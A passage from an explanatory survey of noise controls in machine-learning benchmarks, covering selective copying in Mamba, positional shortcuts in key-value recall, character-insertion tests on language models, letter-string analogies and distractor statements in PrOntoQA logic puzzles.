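y(t) = CB x(t) + CAB x(t − 1) + CA²B x(t − 2) + …

The influence of an earlier input therefore depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. It makes no difference which symbol it was.

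A model can solve plain copying, a classic memory test for recurrent networks, using only the timing of the inputs, without distinguishing one symbol from another. Suppose the model reads "7 2 9" and has to output the same string immediately afterwards. Each symbol is due three steps after it arrives, so the 7 from step 1 is due at step 4, the 2 from step 2 at step 5, and the 9 from step 3 at step 6. A model that gives full weight to the input three steps back, and none to any other, copies every string of this length perfectly.

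Selective copying puts random gaps between the symbols to be copied. In "7 n 2 n n 9", where n is noise, the digits arrive at steps 1, 3 and 6 and must be output at steps 7, 8 and 9, so the delays are 6, 5 and 3 steps. In "n 7 2 n 9 n", the delays are 5, 5 and 4. No fixed set of delays works for both strings, so the model has to respond to what each symbol is.

Mamba can do this because B, C and the size of each update depend on the current input. Gu and Dao prove that, in the simplest case, its rule becomes:

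h(t) = (1 − g(t)) h(t − 1) + g(t) x(t)

Here g(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from x(t). If g(t) is close to 0 whenever the input is an n, the n has almost no effect. g(t) is much like a gate in an LSTM, and Gu and Dao describe the gates of recurrent networks as a special case of their selection mechanism.

"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" trained small two-layer networks on sequences of 4,096 tokens, in which 16 tokens mattered and almost all the rest were a single noise symbol. It tested different layers inside the same architectures to separate the effect of selection, which lets a layer keep or ignore a token depending on its content, from the effect of the architecture. The Hyena layer is time-invariant, meaning that it applies the same operation whatever the tokens are. The H3 and Mamba architectures add gates that multiply signals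 at the same position but can't change how information moves along the sequence.

| Architecture | S4 layer | Hyena layer | Selective layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 18.3% | – | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

Selection made the largest difference in every row. Gates also raised S4's score from 18.3% to about 57%, so time-invariant layers can be of some use when other parts of the network respond to the symbols.

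Gu and Dao base their claim that time-invariant models solve plain copying on the argument about delays and on an earlier study of convolutional networks. They report no scores for their own networks on a clean version of the same length, so we don't know how much the noise lowers the scores. The cause of the drop is still clearer than in most noise controls, because the equations show why a fixed delay fails when the gaps are random.

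Gu and Dao point out that Jing and colleagues had already introduced this task under the name Denoising and used it to evaluate a recurrent network called the gated orthogonal recurrent unit. The task is plain copying with a varying number of blanks under either name, and the change of name has made the earlier results easy to miss.

Gu and Dao also tested networks on sequences with more irrelevant material than those used in training. In a related task, a network reads random symbols and has to recall which one followed a certain symbol earlier in the sequence. All networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. Mamba remained perfect on sequences of more than a million symbols, but three attention-based networks, all perfect at the training length, scored between 27% and 68% at 1,024 symbols. The best of the three differed from the others only in how it represented positions, so much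 of the loss probably came from unfamiliar lengths. Noise that lengthens a benchmark input may therefore cause a similar drop in a model that used no shortcut.

### Shortcuts in key-value recall

Selective copying uses separate-alphabet noise, so Mamba's near-perfect score shows only that it can filter out one known symbol. It may still use shortcuts on other tasks. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in key-value recall, where a network reads a list of pairs, such as "4 7, 3 8, 2 6", and later has to give the value for a key, such as 8 for key 3.

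In the standard version of their test, all the pairs come at the start of the sequence, and the queries come later, scattered among random padding. You et al. trained a Mamba network with about 130 million parameters on this version, and then moved the pairs. In one variant the pairs came at the end of the first half, just before the part with the queries, and in another they were scattered through the first half. The researchers also trained separate networks on each variant.

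| Place of the pairs in training | Tested at the start | Tested before the queries | Tested scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| Before the queries | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The Mamba network trained on the standard version had mostly learned to retrieve values from the beginning of the sequence. A plot of how strongly each part of the input affected its output shows that it still drew on the beginning after the pairs had moved elsewhere. A Transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, scored about 94% on both changed versions after the same training. The moved pairs were therefore still usable, which suggests that Mamba's score dropped because it relied on a positional shortcut.

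You et al. found no such gap in two other networks, Hyena and RWKV, and took this as a sign that the shortcut is peculiar to Mamba. The evidence for that is weak because both networks scored too low for a large gap to appear. They scored below 5% on the changed versions, and also below 5% when they had trained on scattered pairs.

They then looked for a form of string matching. In some sequences, keys and values consisted of two symbols each, with separators between them. A Mamba network trained only on one-symbol keys with two-symbol values scored 99.9% on two-symbol keys. It may have matched only one symbol of each key, which is enough when no other key contains that symbol.

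To test this, they added distractor pairs. They made each distractor's key by replacing the first symbol of a real key, so the second symbol alone no longer identified the right pair. For example, if the key "5 3" has the value "8 1", a distractor might give the key "9 3" the value "2 6". This same-alphabet noise preserves the answer because only one pair has the full key.

Mamba's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 66.0%. It stayed above 90% with four pairs but dropped steeply as the number of pairs grew. Hyena lost 12 points and RWKV lost 13, both from lower starting scores, while the Transformer lost none. You et al. conclude that Mamba relies on parts of keys that it has often seen.

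Another possible reason for the drop is limited memory. Mamba compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, and the distractors doubled the number of pairs it had to store. Adding the same number of unrelated pairs would have been a suitable placebo change, but the study did not do this. Doubling the size of the state raised the score under noise to 78.9%, while quadrupling it lowered the score to 57.1%. Limited memory alone would not produce this pattern, but with results this uneven, it is hard to rule out that memory contributed.

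In a further test, You and colleagues put the same key in four regions of the input with a different value each time, and accepted any of the four values as correct. Networks trained with pairs at the start mostly returned the value from the first quarter, and networks trained with pairs near the queries mostly returned the one from the last quarter. The added pairs are not strictly noise, because they create several right answers, but the results show a positional bias that filtering errors can't explain.

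The researchers suspected the component that sets how strongly Mamba updates its state, which uses a window of only four tokens. They added a second window a quarter as long as the input, which added about 4 million parameters. Accuracy on the distractor test rose from 66.0% to 81.5%. On a harder test, with scattered pairs of four-symbol keys and eight-symbol values, it rose from less than 5% to 80.5%. The positional shortcut was harder to remove. After training with pairs at the start, the modified network scored only 42.0% when the pairs came just before the queries and 35.7% when they were scattered.

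### Distractors that resemble the targets

In *KOSS*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that Mamba can pass the selective copying test by detecting whether an input is non-zero, without using context. To close this loophole, they added distractors that resemble the tokens to be copied but are irrelevant. The other settings followed Gu and Dao's, with sequences of 4,096 tokens, 16 of them to be remembered. The number of added distractors ranged from zero to eight, or half the number of relevant tokens.

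With the full number of distractors, Mamba scored 13.5% and S4 17.2%. KOSS, the network that Wang and colleagues propose, scored 79.2%. Its design borrows from the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from unreliable measurements. At each step, KOSS compares the input with a prediction based on its internal state and uses the difference to determine how much of the input to take in, so the same symbol can have a larger effect in some contexts than in others. In Mamba, the strength of an update depends on the input and not directly on the state.

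Mamba's low score is striking because Gu and Dao reported 99.8% for it without such distractors. S4 scored only 18.3% in their test, so its low score here is not surprising. Part of Mamba's drop may also come from how errors spread in a copying task. If a network stores one distractor by mistake, every later symbol in its answer can shift by one place, so a few filtering errors may make most of the output wrong.

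It is less clear why KOSS did well. The distractors mimic the targets, and the task description gives no rule for telling them apart. If there were none, nobody could know which tokens to copy, and the noise would not be answer-preserving. KOSS's score of 79.2% makes that unlikely, but doesn't show which cue it used. KOSS also differs from Mamba in using a frequency analysis of the whole sequence to estimate how fast the input is changing, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this from that of the context-dependent updates.

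A task with an explicit rule avoids the problem. Zuhri and colleagues include one in Tasklets under the name of flip-flop language modelling. The letter w tells the network to store the next digit, i tells it to ignore the next digit, and r asks for the stored digit:

w 7 i 3 i 5 r → 7

The 3 and the 5 are same-alphabet noise. A network that repeats the latest digit gets this item wrong. One that always deletes certain digits also fails, because the next item may require it to store a 3. The rule is simple enough that anyone can check that only one answer is correct. Zuhri and colleagues report that most of the architectures they tested learned the formal-language tasks, including this one, as far as the architectures' designs allowed.

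### Noise in benchmarks of network designs

Researchers now also use noisy symbol tasks, which take little compute, to choose between network designs before a large training run. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* compared 21 small designs on six types of task, including selective copying and a noisy form of key-value recall. In the recall task, the pairing of keys and values changes from one sequence to the next, so a network can't memorise it during training. Noise tokens from a separate alphabet appear between the pairs in varying patterns, and the network has to learn which tokens are noise.

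Each score in the study is an average over many settings, which varied in sequence length, number of different symbols, amount of training data and, in the two noisy tasks, share of noise. The researchers gave all networks with a fixed-size state the same total memory and kept only the best training run for each setting, so a design is less likely to fail on noisy input merely because it has less memory or an unsuitable learning rate. Designs that alternated different types of layer did best, with an average gain of 8.1% across the six tasks.

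Tasklets, which Zuhri and colleagues released in November 2026, extends the comparison to 24 architectures. The networks have 150,000 to 200,000 parameters, and one training run takes about seven minutes on a single graphics card. Each task has 100,000 training items and 3,000 test items. In selective copying, the source contains 128 symbols and the noise probability is 0.3. Noisy recall uses the same noise probability, with a context of 128 symbols followed by 32 queries. Its distractors can separate a key from its value.

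A noise density of 30% is low compared with the more than 99% in Gu and Dao's version, but it is enough to block copying by position. If each slot independently has a 30% chance of containing noise, the tenth relevant symbol is most often in the thirteenth slot, but it is there in only about 17% of items. Tasklets also counts a copying item as correct only if the whole output is right, so a network that reads fixed slots would almost never get an item right.

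Attention-based networks did best on the recall tasks, and some recurrent designs that can overwrite individual stored pairs did nearly as well. Most models in the Mamba family struggled with both recall and copying, as did the older recurrent networks, including LSTMs.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones, in which Mamba solved selective copying and LSTM carried a symbol past 1,000 distractors, because the networks had to remember more. LSTM had to retain one symbol in Task 2c, and Mamba 16 in Gu and Dao's test. With 128 source symbols and 30% noise, a network has to reproduce about 90, and Zuhri and colleagues deliberately made the networks' internal states smaller than the sequences. A low score on selective copying can therefore mean that a network filtered the noise correctly but ran out of memory.

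The clean and noisy recall tasks in Tasklets are useful to compare because both have a context of 128 symbols and 32 queries, so length alone can't explain a difference in scores. But the distractors take up room that would otherwise hold pairs. The clean context has space for 64 pairs, and if 30% of the noisy context is noise, it has space for only about 45. The noisy task requires more filtering but less memory, so a network could score similarly on both even if the noise did hurt its recall. Keeping the number of pairs constant would avoid this problem but make the noisy sequences longer.

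### From small networks to pretrained models

Most of these experiments train a new network for each version of the task, so they measure whether a design can learn to handle noise, not how an already trained network gets its answers. For example, the LSTM's success on Task 2b does not prove that the LSTMs trained on Task 2a ignored the fixed filler. They may have learned to depend on it too, and the only way to find out would have been to test those same networks with random filler. You and colleagues did run this kind of test when they trained Mamba with the pairs in one place and then tested it with the pairs moved.

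A noise control for a language model is also of this kind, but the model may have had much less preparation. Gu and Dao's networks had 400,000 training steps to learn that one symbol was irrelevant, while a language model may get a sentence of instructions and a few examples, or nothing at all. It may therefore fail to filter noise that a tiny trained network handles easily. But it may also have another way to do the task when noise blocks its shortcut. Results from small networks don't predict which of these will happen.

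The shortcuts may not carry over to language models either. Copying with a fixed delay is a natural solution for a time-invariant layer, and the preference for the start of the sequence was strong in Mamba but slight in a Transformer with the same training. Language models that rely on attention could have other shortcuts that these tasks were not designed to reveal. Nobody has a full list of the regularities in a language model's training text, whereas the designers of an artificial task know every regularity in its sequences.

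There is some evidence that results on artificial tasks help predict how larger models perform. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that designs with better average scores on the small tasks also tended to predict text better. The relationship was strongest among variants of the same design and noisier between different families. This supports using such tasks to choose an architecture. It can't show whether a particular language model passed a particular benchmark by copying, because the study links average scores to general performance and does not examine how the models reached their answers.

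You et al. also trained their modified Mamba on ordinary text, which allows a more direct comparison. The change that had added 15 points on the distractor test modestly improved text prediction, but accuracy on three common-sense benchmarks barely moved. It rose from 62.1% to 62.6% on PIQA, from 28.7% to 28.8% on HellaSwag and from 52.3% to 52.4% on WinoGrande. The models had seen only 3 billion tokens, and on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, both versions did little better than guessing. The benchmarks may have been too hard for these models to show any benefit from better filtering.

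## Symbols inserted into strings given to language models

A pretrained language model has already learned how words are spelt, so it has more information for interpreting a noisy string than a small network trained from scratch. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, includes a test of this. GPT-3 had to recover a word whose letters were separated by random punctuation marks or spaces, such as "m.u!s/e.u!m" for "museum". It recovered about 67% of the words after many solved examples, 45% after one, and 8% with only an instruction. The kind of noise was the same in all three conditions, so noise alone can't explain the low score without examples.

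GPT-3's task is a filter-only test, because the model only has to remove the noise. But the score may overstate how well GPT-3 filtered, because a model that makes out the first few letters of "museum" can guess the rest from its knowledge of English. That knowledge would not help with a string like "7 2 9".

### Symbol removal with spaced letters

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, from November 2026, uses a similar symbol-removal task. The model sees a few solved examples and then a new string to clean. Unlike in GPT-3's task, spaces separate all the characters, so "museum" might appear as "m 4 u 2 s 7 e 1 u 9 m". The researchers wanted to test whether a model could infer a rule for handling symbols and apply it, and they added the spaces so that tokenization would not affect the result.

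They also tried punctuation marks in place of digits, and accuracy varied a lot with the choice of symbol. This is surprising, because keeping only the letters works in both cases. Filtering results measured with digits therefore may not hold for punctuation marks. Accuracy varied just as much in a related task, where the model had to pick out one marked word from a list of eight. The researchers tried seven ways of marking the word, including "[chair]", "# chair" and "keep chair". They took this variation as a reason to rely more on how well their models predicted ordinary text.

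These models had at most 1.2 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of symbol. In both this task and GPT-3's, the noise alternates with the letters, so a model can succeed by copying every second character without distinguishing letters from noise.

### How inserted characters change the tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A common word like "the" is usually a single token. If a foreign character follows each letter, the same word may become six tokens, and the model has to recognise it from pieces it rarely saw in training. Its score may then drop because it had trouble reading the question, even if it could have done the reasoning.

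In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from cheating in online exams by pasting the questions into a chatbot. Their method adds invisible Unicode characters after every visible character, including spaces and punctuation marks. The question looks normal on the screen, but the copied text includes the invisible characters. With one, two or three insertions per character, they make up 50%, 67% or 75% of the copied text.

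They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. "Thinking" in the table is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Clean | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
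| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The clean scores all lie within about two points of each other, while the scores with three insertions range from 2% to 71%. The experiment tests robustness, and its results mainly show how well each model reads damaged text. They don't establish that Qwen3-30B relied on a shortcut that DeepSeek-Reasoner didn't need, because the insertions leave every word and number in its original order, so a model that can read through them can use the same shortcuts as before.

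### Separating broken words from noise

Zhuo and colleagues also measured the effect of splitting words into characters without adding noise, by forcing the tokenizer to make every character a separate token. Qwen3-30B without thinking scored 91.4% on this text, compared with 94.1% on normally tokenized text. Adding one invisible character after each visible one lowered its score to 43.4%. Splitting the words therefore accounts for less than 3 of the 51 points it lost, and the noise accounts for the rest. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, scoring 93.6% on normal text, 88.3% with separate characters and 10.0% with the invisible characters added.

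Small models had much more trouble when every character was a separate token. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 85.3% to 58.6%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%. If a tester added noise to these models' inputs, a large part of any drop in score could come from how the tokenizer splits the text.

A different problem arises when the tokenizer joins the noise to the text. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the visible letter "A" instead of invisible characters. Qwen3-30B's score fell to 3.2% with one "A" after each character, lower than with two "A"s. They found that the tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring character, so the original letter no longer had its own token. When they forced every character to be a separate token, the anomaly disappeared.

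The spaces in the symbol-removal task are a simple protection against such merging. They also make the text unusual, but a tester can put the same spaces in the clean version, so that any difference between the two scores is more likely to come from the noise.

### Variety and random positions

Asterisks lowered Qwen3-30B's score far more than a single invisible character repeated throughout the text. Invisible characters lowered it more when Zhuo and colleagues drew them from a larger set, perhaps because it was harder for the model to recognise them all as noise.

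They also varied how many characters they inserted at each point. With exactly one insertion per character, Qwen3-30B scored 57.5% with thinking and 43.4% without. When the number varied randomly between zero and two, which kept the average at one, the scores fell to 45.7% and 25.8%. At an average of two insertions, randomness made almost no difference, probably because the scores were already close to zero.

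Random positions stop a model from copying a fixed slot, but here they lowered scores by 12 to 18 points on a task where no one suspected that shortcut. A regular pattern would be easier to read, but the model could still copy from a fixed slot. The noise control, which measures how well a model filters out the symbols, therefore has to use the same random pattern as the main test.

### Writing out the clean text first

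Some models wrote out the problem without the noise before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to help sort its own answers by whether it had done this. These were answers to problems with one insertion per character, given with thinking mode off.

| What the model wrote before solving | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The clean problem, correctly restored | 22.4% | 93% |
| The clean problem, with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
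| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model restored the problem correctly, it was about as accurate as on clean problems, where it scored 94.1%. This suggests that it lost most of its points through poor filtering. However, the problems it restored may also have been easier to solve.

Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding a solved example raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B improved even more after seeing an example, from 10.0% to 50.8%. It had tried to write out the clean problem in only 5% of its answers, but did so every time with the example, so its first score greatly understated how well it could filter. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 67% on scrambled words may have had a similar cause. Instructions and examples helped Qwen3-30B much less when there were two or three insertions per character,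 and its best score with three was 8.5%.

By a rough calculation, filtering errors could explain about 12 of the 15 points that Qwen3-30B still lost after seeing an example. With the example, it restored 87.5% of the problems correctly. If it solved those as well as it solved clean problems and got all the others wrong, it would score 0.875 × 94.1%, or about 82%. Its actual score was 78.8%. A tester who saw only the fall from 94.1% to 43.4% could easily have blamed most of it on a shortcut.

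### Reading through the noise

The models don't seem to remove the noise by copying one character, skipping the next and so on, as a person might. When Qwen3-30B restored the word "the", it produced a single token instead of spelling the word out, even when the solved example in the prompt had a separate token for each letter. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the model recovers the meaning of the text while processing it, before writing out the clean version. Some attention heads in a related model, Qwen3-14B, do attend mainly to the real characters, but this alone doesn't show how the model uses them.

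The effect of length supports their explanation. They put irrelevant background text in front of each problem, in three lengths, and tested Qwen3-30B with and without noise:

| Background text | Clean | One insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 43.4% |
| Short | 93.6% | 37.0% |
| Medium | 93.5% | 28.9% |
| Long | 93.2% | 5.2% |

The background text alone lowered the score almost not at all, but in a noisy input it lowered the score by up to 38 points. A fixed rule such as "skip every second character" should work equally well at any length, whereas an approximate method that makes occasional mistakes would have more chances to fail in a longer text.

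These results also limit what a filter-only test can measure. If a model recovers words partly from their meaning, it may filter sentences better than random strings. The filter-only test therefore needs strings of the same kind and length as the main test, or it will give the wrong correction.

### Analogies with interleaved letters

Letter-string analogies combine noise with a small reasoning problem. The solver sees how one string changes and has to change another string in the same way:

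a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

In the first line, the last letter moves on by one place in the alphabet, so the natural answer is i j k m. The noisy version puts an x after every letter of the second string:

a b c d → a b c e

i x j x k x l x → ?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a set of such problems to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The interleaved x's were one of six complications, which they called generalisations. The others included doubling each letter, reversing the order and replacing letters with numbers. Some problems combined two or three of them, as in this example with doubled letters, reversed order and x's:

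a b c → a b d

l l x k k x j j x i i x → ?

GPT-3 did better than the students overall, mainly because it did better on the problems without complications. Each added complication roughly halved GPT-3's odds of answering correctly and reduced the students' odds by about a third. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.7.

There is little evidence about the effect of the x's alone. Each student attempted only one problem in which the x's were the sole complication, and GPT-3 attempted 50. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The problems with x's also used different letters and rules from the problems without them, so they can't be compared with otherwise identical problems.

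The x's are a weak noise control. They follow the letters at regular intervals, so the last real letter is always second to last and a model can still find it by position. A fixed rule can also delete the x's, except in rare cases where x belongs to the sequence.

The x's may not even preserve the answer. The example doesn't show whether the answer should keep them, as in "i x j x k x m x", or leave them out, as in "i j k m", so a solver could filter out the noise correctly and still be marked wrong for its format. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, points out that letter-string problems have no single correct answer, although people usually agree on one. Webb and colleagues had used their own judgement to decide which answers to accept.

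Problems without added noise can already reveal one kind of copying. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell, the string "f g h i" changes to "f g h j". A solver asked to change "e f g h" in the same way may wrongly answer "e f g j", copying the j instead of moving the last letter on by one, from h to i.

### People also lose points

Lewis and Mitchell repeated the experiment with new participants and three GPT models, and added problems with shuffled alphabets and with symbols instead of letters. The table gives average accuracy across all alphabets by number of complications:

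| Solver | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

With the first complication, people's scores fell by about 40 points, compared with 15 to 18 for the models. Because people's scores fell more, a drop of this kind isn't enough to prove that the models used a shortcut. The complications probably made the problems harder for everyone. The averages combine the x's with the other five complications, and not every column covers the same set of alphabets, so they can't show how much of the drop came from noise.

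Changing the alphabet showed a clearer difference between people and models. On problems without complications, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell. In separate checks on unfamiliar alphabets, GPT-4 named the next or previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell did not similarly check whether the models could remove the x's, because their study was about alphabets.

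Lewis and Mitchell found a stronger effect of position in another type of problem from Webb and colleagues, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices. In this intelligence test, the solver completes a three-by-three grid. The text version uses digits and always leaves the bottom right entry blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with other symbols hardly changed accuracy for GPT-4 or people.

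Moving the gap adds no noise, but like randomly placed noise it changes where the answer belongs. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had probably understood the format, but this doesn't prove that it had been copying. When the gap is in the last corner, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the gap is elsewhere, it has to go back to an earlier place in the grid. The GPT models in these comparisons are also several years old, and Lewis and Mitchell did not let them reason step by step, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

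### When copying is the harder route

Copying a long string isn't always easier than doing the task, though noise controls often assume it is. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, from July 2026, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. The models also made mistakes when asked to convert a list of several hundred measurements into a Python list without changing the numbers.

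The tokenizer is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers chose symbols that the tokenizers would keep apart, such as "a" and "b". If a tokenizer tended to merge runs of 0s and 1s, they used "000" and "111" as the two symbols instead.

One experiment used strings of 1,000 symbols, made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changing some of the symbols at random. The more of the repeated blocks were left intact, the less often the models copied the whole string correctly.

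The researchers explain this by distinguishing two ways of copying. A model can work out which position it has reached and retrieve the symbol from the same position in the input. Alternatively, it can look at the last few symbols it wrote, find them in the input and repeat whatever comes next, as an induction head does. The second method fails when the same few symbols occur in several places. Suppose the input is:

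0 1 1 0 1 0

After writing "0 1", the model finds this pair twice in the input, followed once by 1 and once by 0. The researchers found signs of both methods in a small network they trained to copy. They also proved that a two-layer network can copy by position, so the failures probably come from what models learn in training rather than a limit of the design.

This probably affects noise controls in two ways, although the study did not test strings with inserted noise. First, noise that repeats one symbol creates the kind of ambiguity that makes copying unreliable. In "7 n 2 n n 9", an n may be followed by 2, 9 or another n, so such noise could disrupt copying even where its positions are predictable. Second, a model may fail a filter-only test with long strings because it can't reproduce the cleaned string, even if it can identify which symbols to ignore. Asking for one symbol of the cleaned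 string, such as the fifth, would avoid much of the copying but require counting, so short strings are a safer choice.

Copying a single name or number is still easy, but for longer answers a tester should check whether the model can carry out the suspected copying rule.

### Wrong examples in rule-induction tests

Some experiments use "noise" to mean wrong examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, showed models ten examples of an unknown rule and asked them to write the rule as a short program. They ran the program on ten new inputs and counted the problem as solved only if every output was right. In the noisy versions, they replaced one, two or three of the correct examples with wrong ones and said in the prompt that some examples might be wrong.

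One set of problems used addition in base 7, 8 or 9. In base 8, for instance, 25 + 16 = 43, and a wrong example would give the ordinary base-10 sum, 41. Others used ciphers, with wrong letters in some coded words, or operations on lists of numbers, with wrong numbers in some results.

The effects varied by task and model. On the list problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 39.9% with no wrong examples to 26.1% with three. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with one or two wrong examples but fell to 64.7% with three. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the same cipher fell from 50.0% to 24.3% with one wrong example and to 11.0% with three.

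These drops are not evidence of a shortcut, because the wrong examples do not preserve the answer. They contradict the original rule, which remains correct only because the solver is supposed to trust the majority. Replacing correct examples also leaves less evidence for the rule, since with three wrong examples only seven of the ten support it. A model could lose points by trying to fit every example, which would be reasonable in most other tests.

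An answer-preserving version would keep all ten correct examples and add material the solver knows to ignore. For a rule that sorts lists, it might include "3 # 1 # 2 → 1 2 3" and state that the # has no meaning. The solver would then have to filter out the added material, whereas the original test requires it to decide which evidence to believe.

Li and colleagues used a measure that would also be useful in noise controls. Their consistency score is the share of problems on which a model has the same result, success or failure, with and without noise. In some cases average accuracy did not change but the consistency score was only 70%, because the model newly failed 15% of the problems and newly solved another 15%.

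An unchanged average is weaker evidence that noise had no effect if noise can help on some items and hurt on others. Comparing results item by item reveals these changes, but some may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running the clean version twice would show how many results change without noise.

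## Distractor statements in logic puzzles

Adding whole statements to a puzzle leaves its words intact, so it avoids the tokenizer problems that inserted symbols cause. Logic puzzles suit this kind of noise because a program can generate them and track which statements the answer depends on. They also provide an unusually clear example of a shortcut that researchers found, explained and then blocked.

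### One sentence gives the answer away

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated puzzles about concepts and their properties. The following puzzle fills out one of their examples:

A logic puzzle might state that every cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is a mammal, every mammal is a vertebrate, and Sally is a cat. It then asks whether the statement "Sally is a vertebrate" is true or false.

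The intended solution infers in three steps that Sally, a cat, is a carnivore, therefore a mammal, and therefore a vertebrate. But a model can also find the answer by searching for the word "vertebrate" and checking whether "not" comes before it, because the program that writes the puzzles mentions the queried property in exactly one sentence. The answer is true if that sentence has the form "Every ... is a vertebrate" and false if it has the form "Every ... is not a vertebrate", whatever fills the gap. This string matching works equally well however many steps the intended solution takes.

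Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, chose between true and false "almost perfectly" on such puzzles. They don't give the exact score.

### What the distractor removes and what it leaves

To block the shortcut, they added one sentence to each puzzle. It introduces a concept with no link to the others and gives it the opposite property. In Sally's puzzle it could be:

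Every insect is not a vertebrate.

Nothing in the puzzle suggests that Sally is an insect, so the answer is still "true". But a model that searches for "vertebrate" now finds two sentences that point to opposite answers. If it picks one at random, it is right half the time, which is chance for a true-or-false question. The distractor therefore meets both conditions for a noise control. Saparov and He insert it at a random place so that a model can't use its position to skip it.

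One remaining cue is that "insect" occurs in no other sentence, whereas "mammal" also occurs in the sentence about carnivores. The concept that settles the question always occurs at least twice, because some other statement has to lead to it. A program could find the two sentences about vertebrates, discard the one whose concept occurs nowhere else, and read the answer from the other. The same method works on a puzzle that Saparov and He print with invented concepts, where "yumpuses" are hot and "dumpuses" are not, and only dumpuses appear in other sentences. Adding "Every beetle is an insect" to Sally's puzzle would remove this cue, since "insect" would then occur twice.

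InstructGPT probably didn't use this longer rule, which would work for any number of steps and any order of sentences. The model's accuracy fell to chance when the concepts were invented, the proof took five steps, and the sentences appeared in the reverse of the order needed for the proof.

Saparov and He also checked the model's reasoning by showing it eight solved puzzles, having it write out its steps, and using a program to test whether each step followed from the earlier ones. Across 48 experiments with 400 puzzles each, the share of correct answers closely tracked the share of valid proofs, as long as proofs were allowed to skip steps. This is good evidence that correct answers mostly came from reasoning when the distractor was present.

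The errors did not always involve the distractor. In the puzzle about yumpuses, InstructGPT never mentioned yumpuses. It correctly deduced that Alex was a dumpus, which was enough to conclude that Alex was not hot. It then went through several more concepts instead of drawing that conclusion, and gave the wrong answer. More generally, the first mistake in a failed proof was most often a valid but unhelpful step.

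A distractor also can't stop a model from using general knowledge. Anyone who knows that cats are vertebrates can answer the question about Sally without reading the rules. Saparov and He therefore used invented concepts in some puzzles and false statements about real ones, such as "All mammals are cats", in others. InstructGPT did much better when the statements were true.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same puzzles

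McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, put numbers on the shortcut. In December 2023 they gave PrOntoQA puzzles to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call GPT-3, without asking either model to explain its reasoning. The two models scored as follows:

| Model and type of statement | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, true | 99.4% | – |
| GPT-3.5, invented | 90.2% | – |
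| GPT-3.5, false | 68.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4, false | 97.4% | 83.3% |

General knowledge could explain the 99.4%, but not the 90.2%. The scores with distractors come only from puzzles with false statements, so the fair comparison for GPT-3.5 is between 68.6% without distractors and 48.7% with them. The 68.6% is uncertain, because the separate scores for puzzles of one to five steps average 77.6%. With either starting score, GPT-3.5 dropped to the level of guessing.

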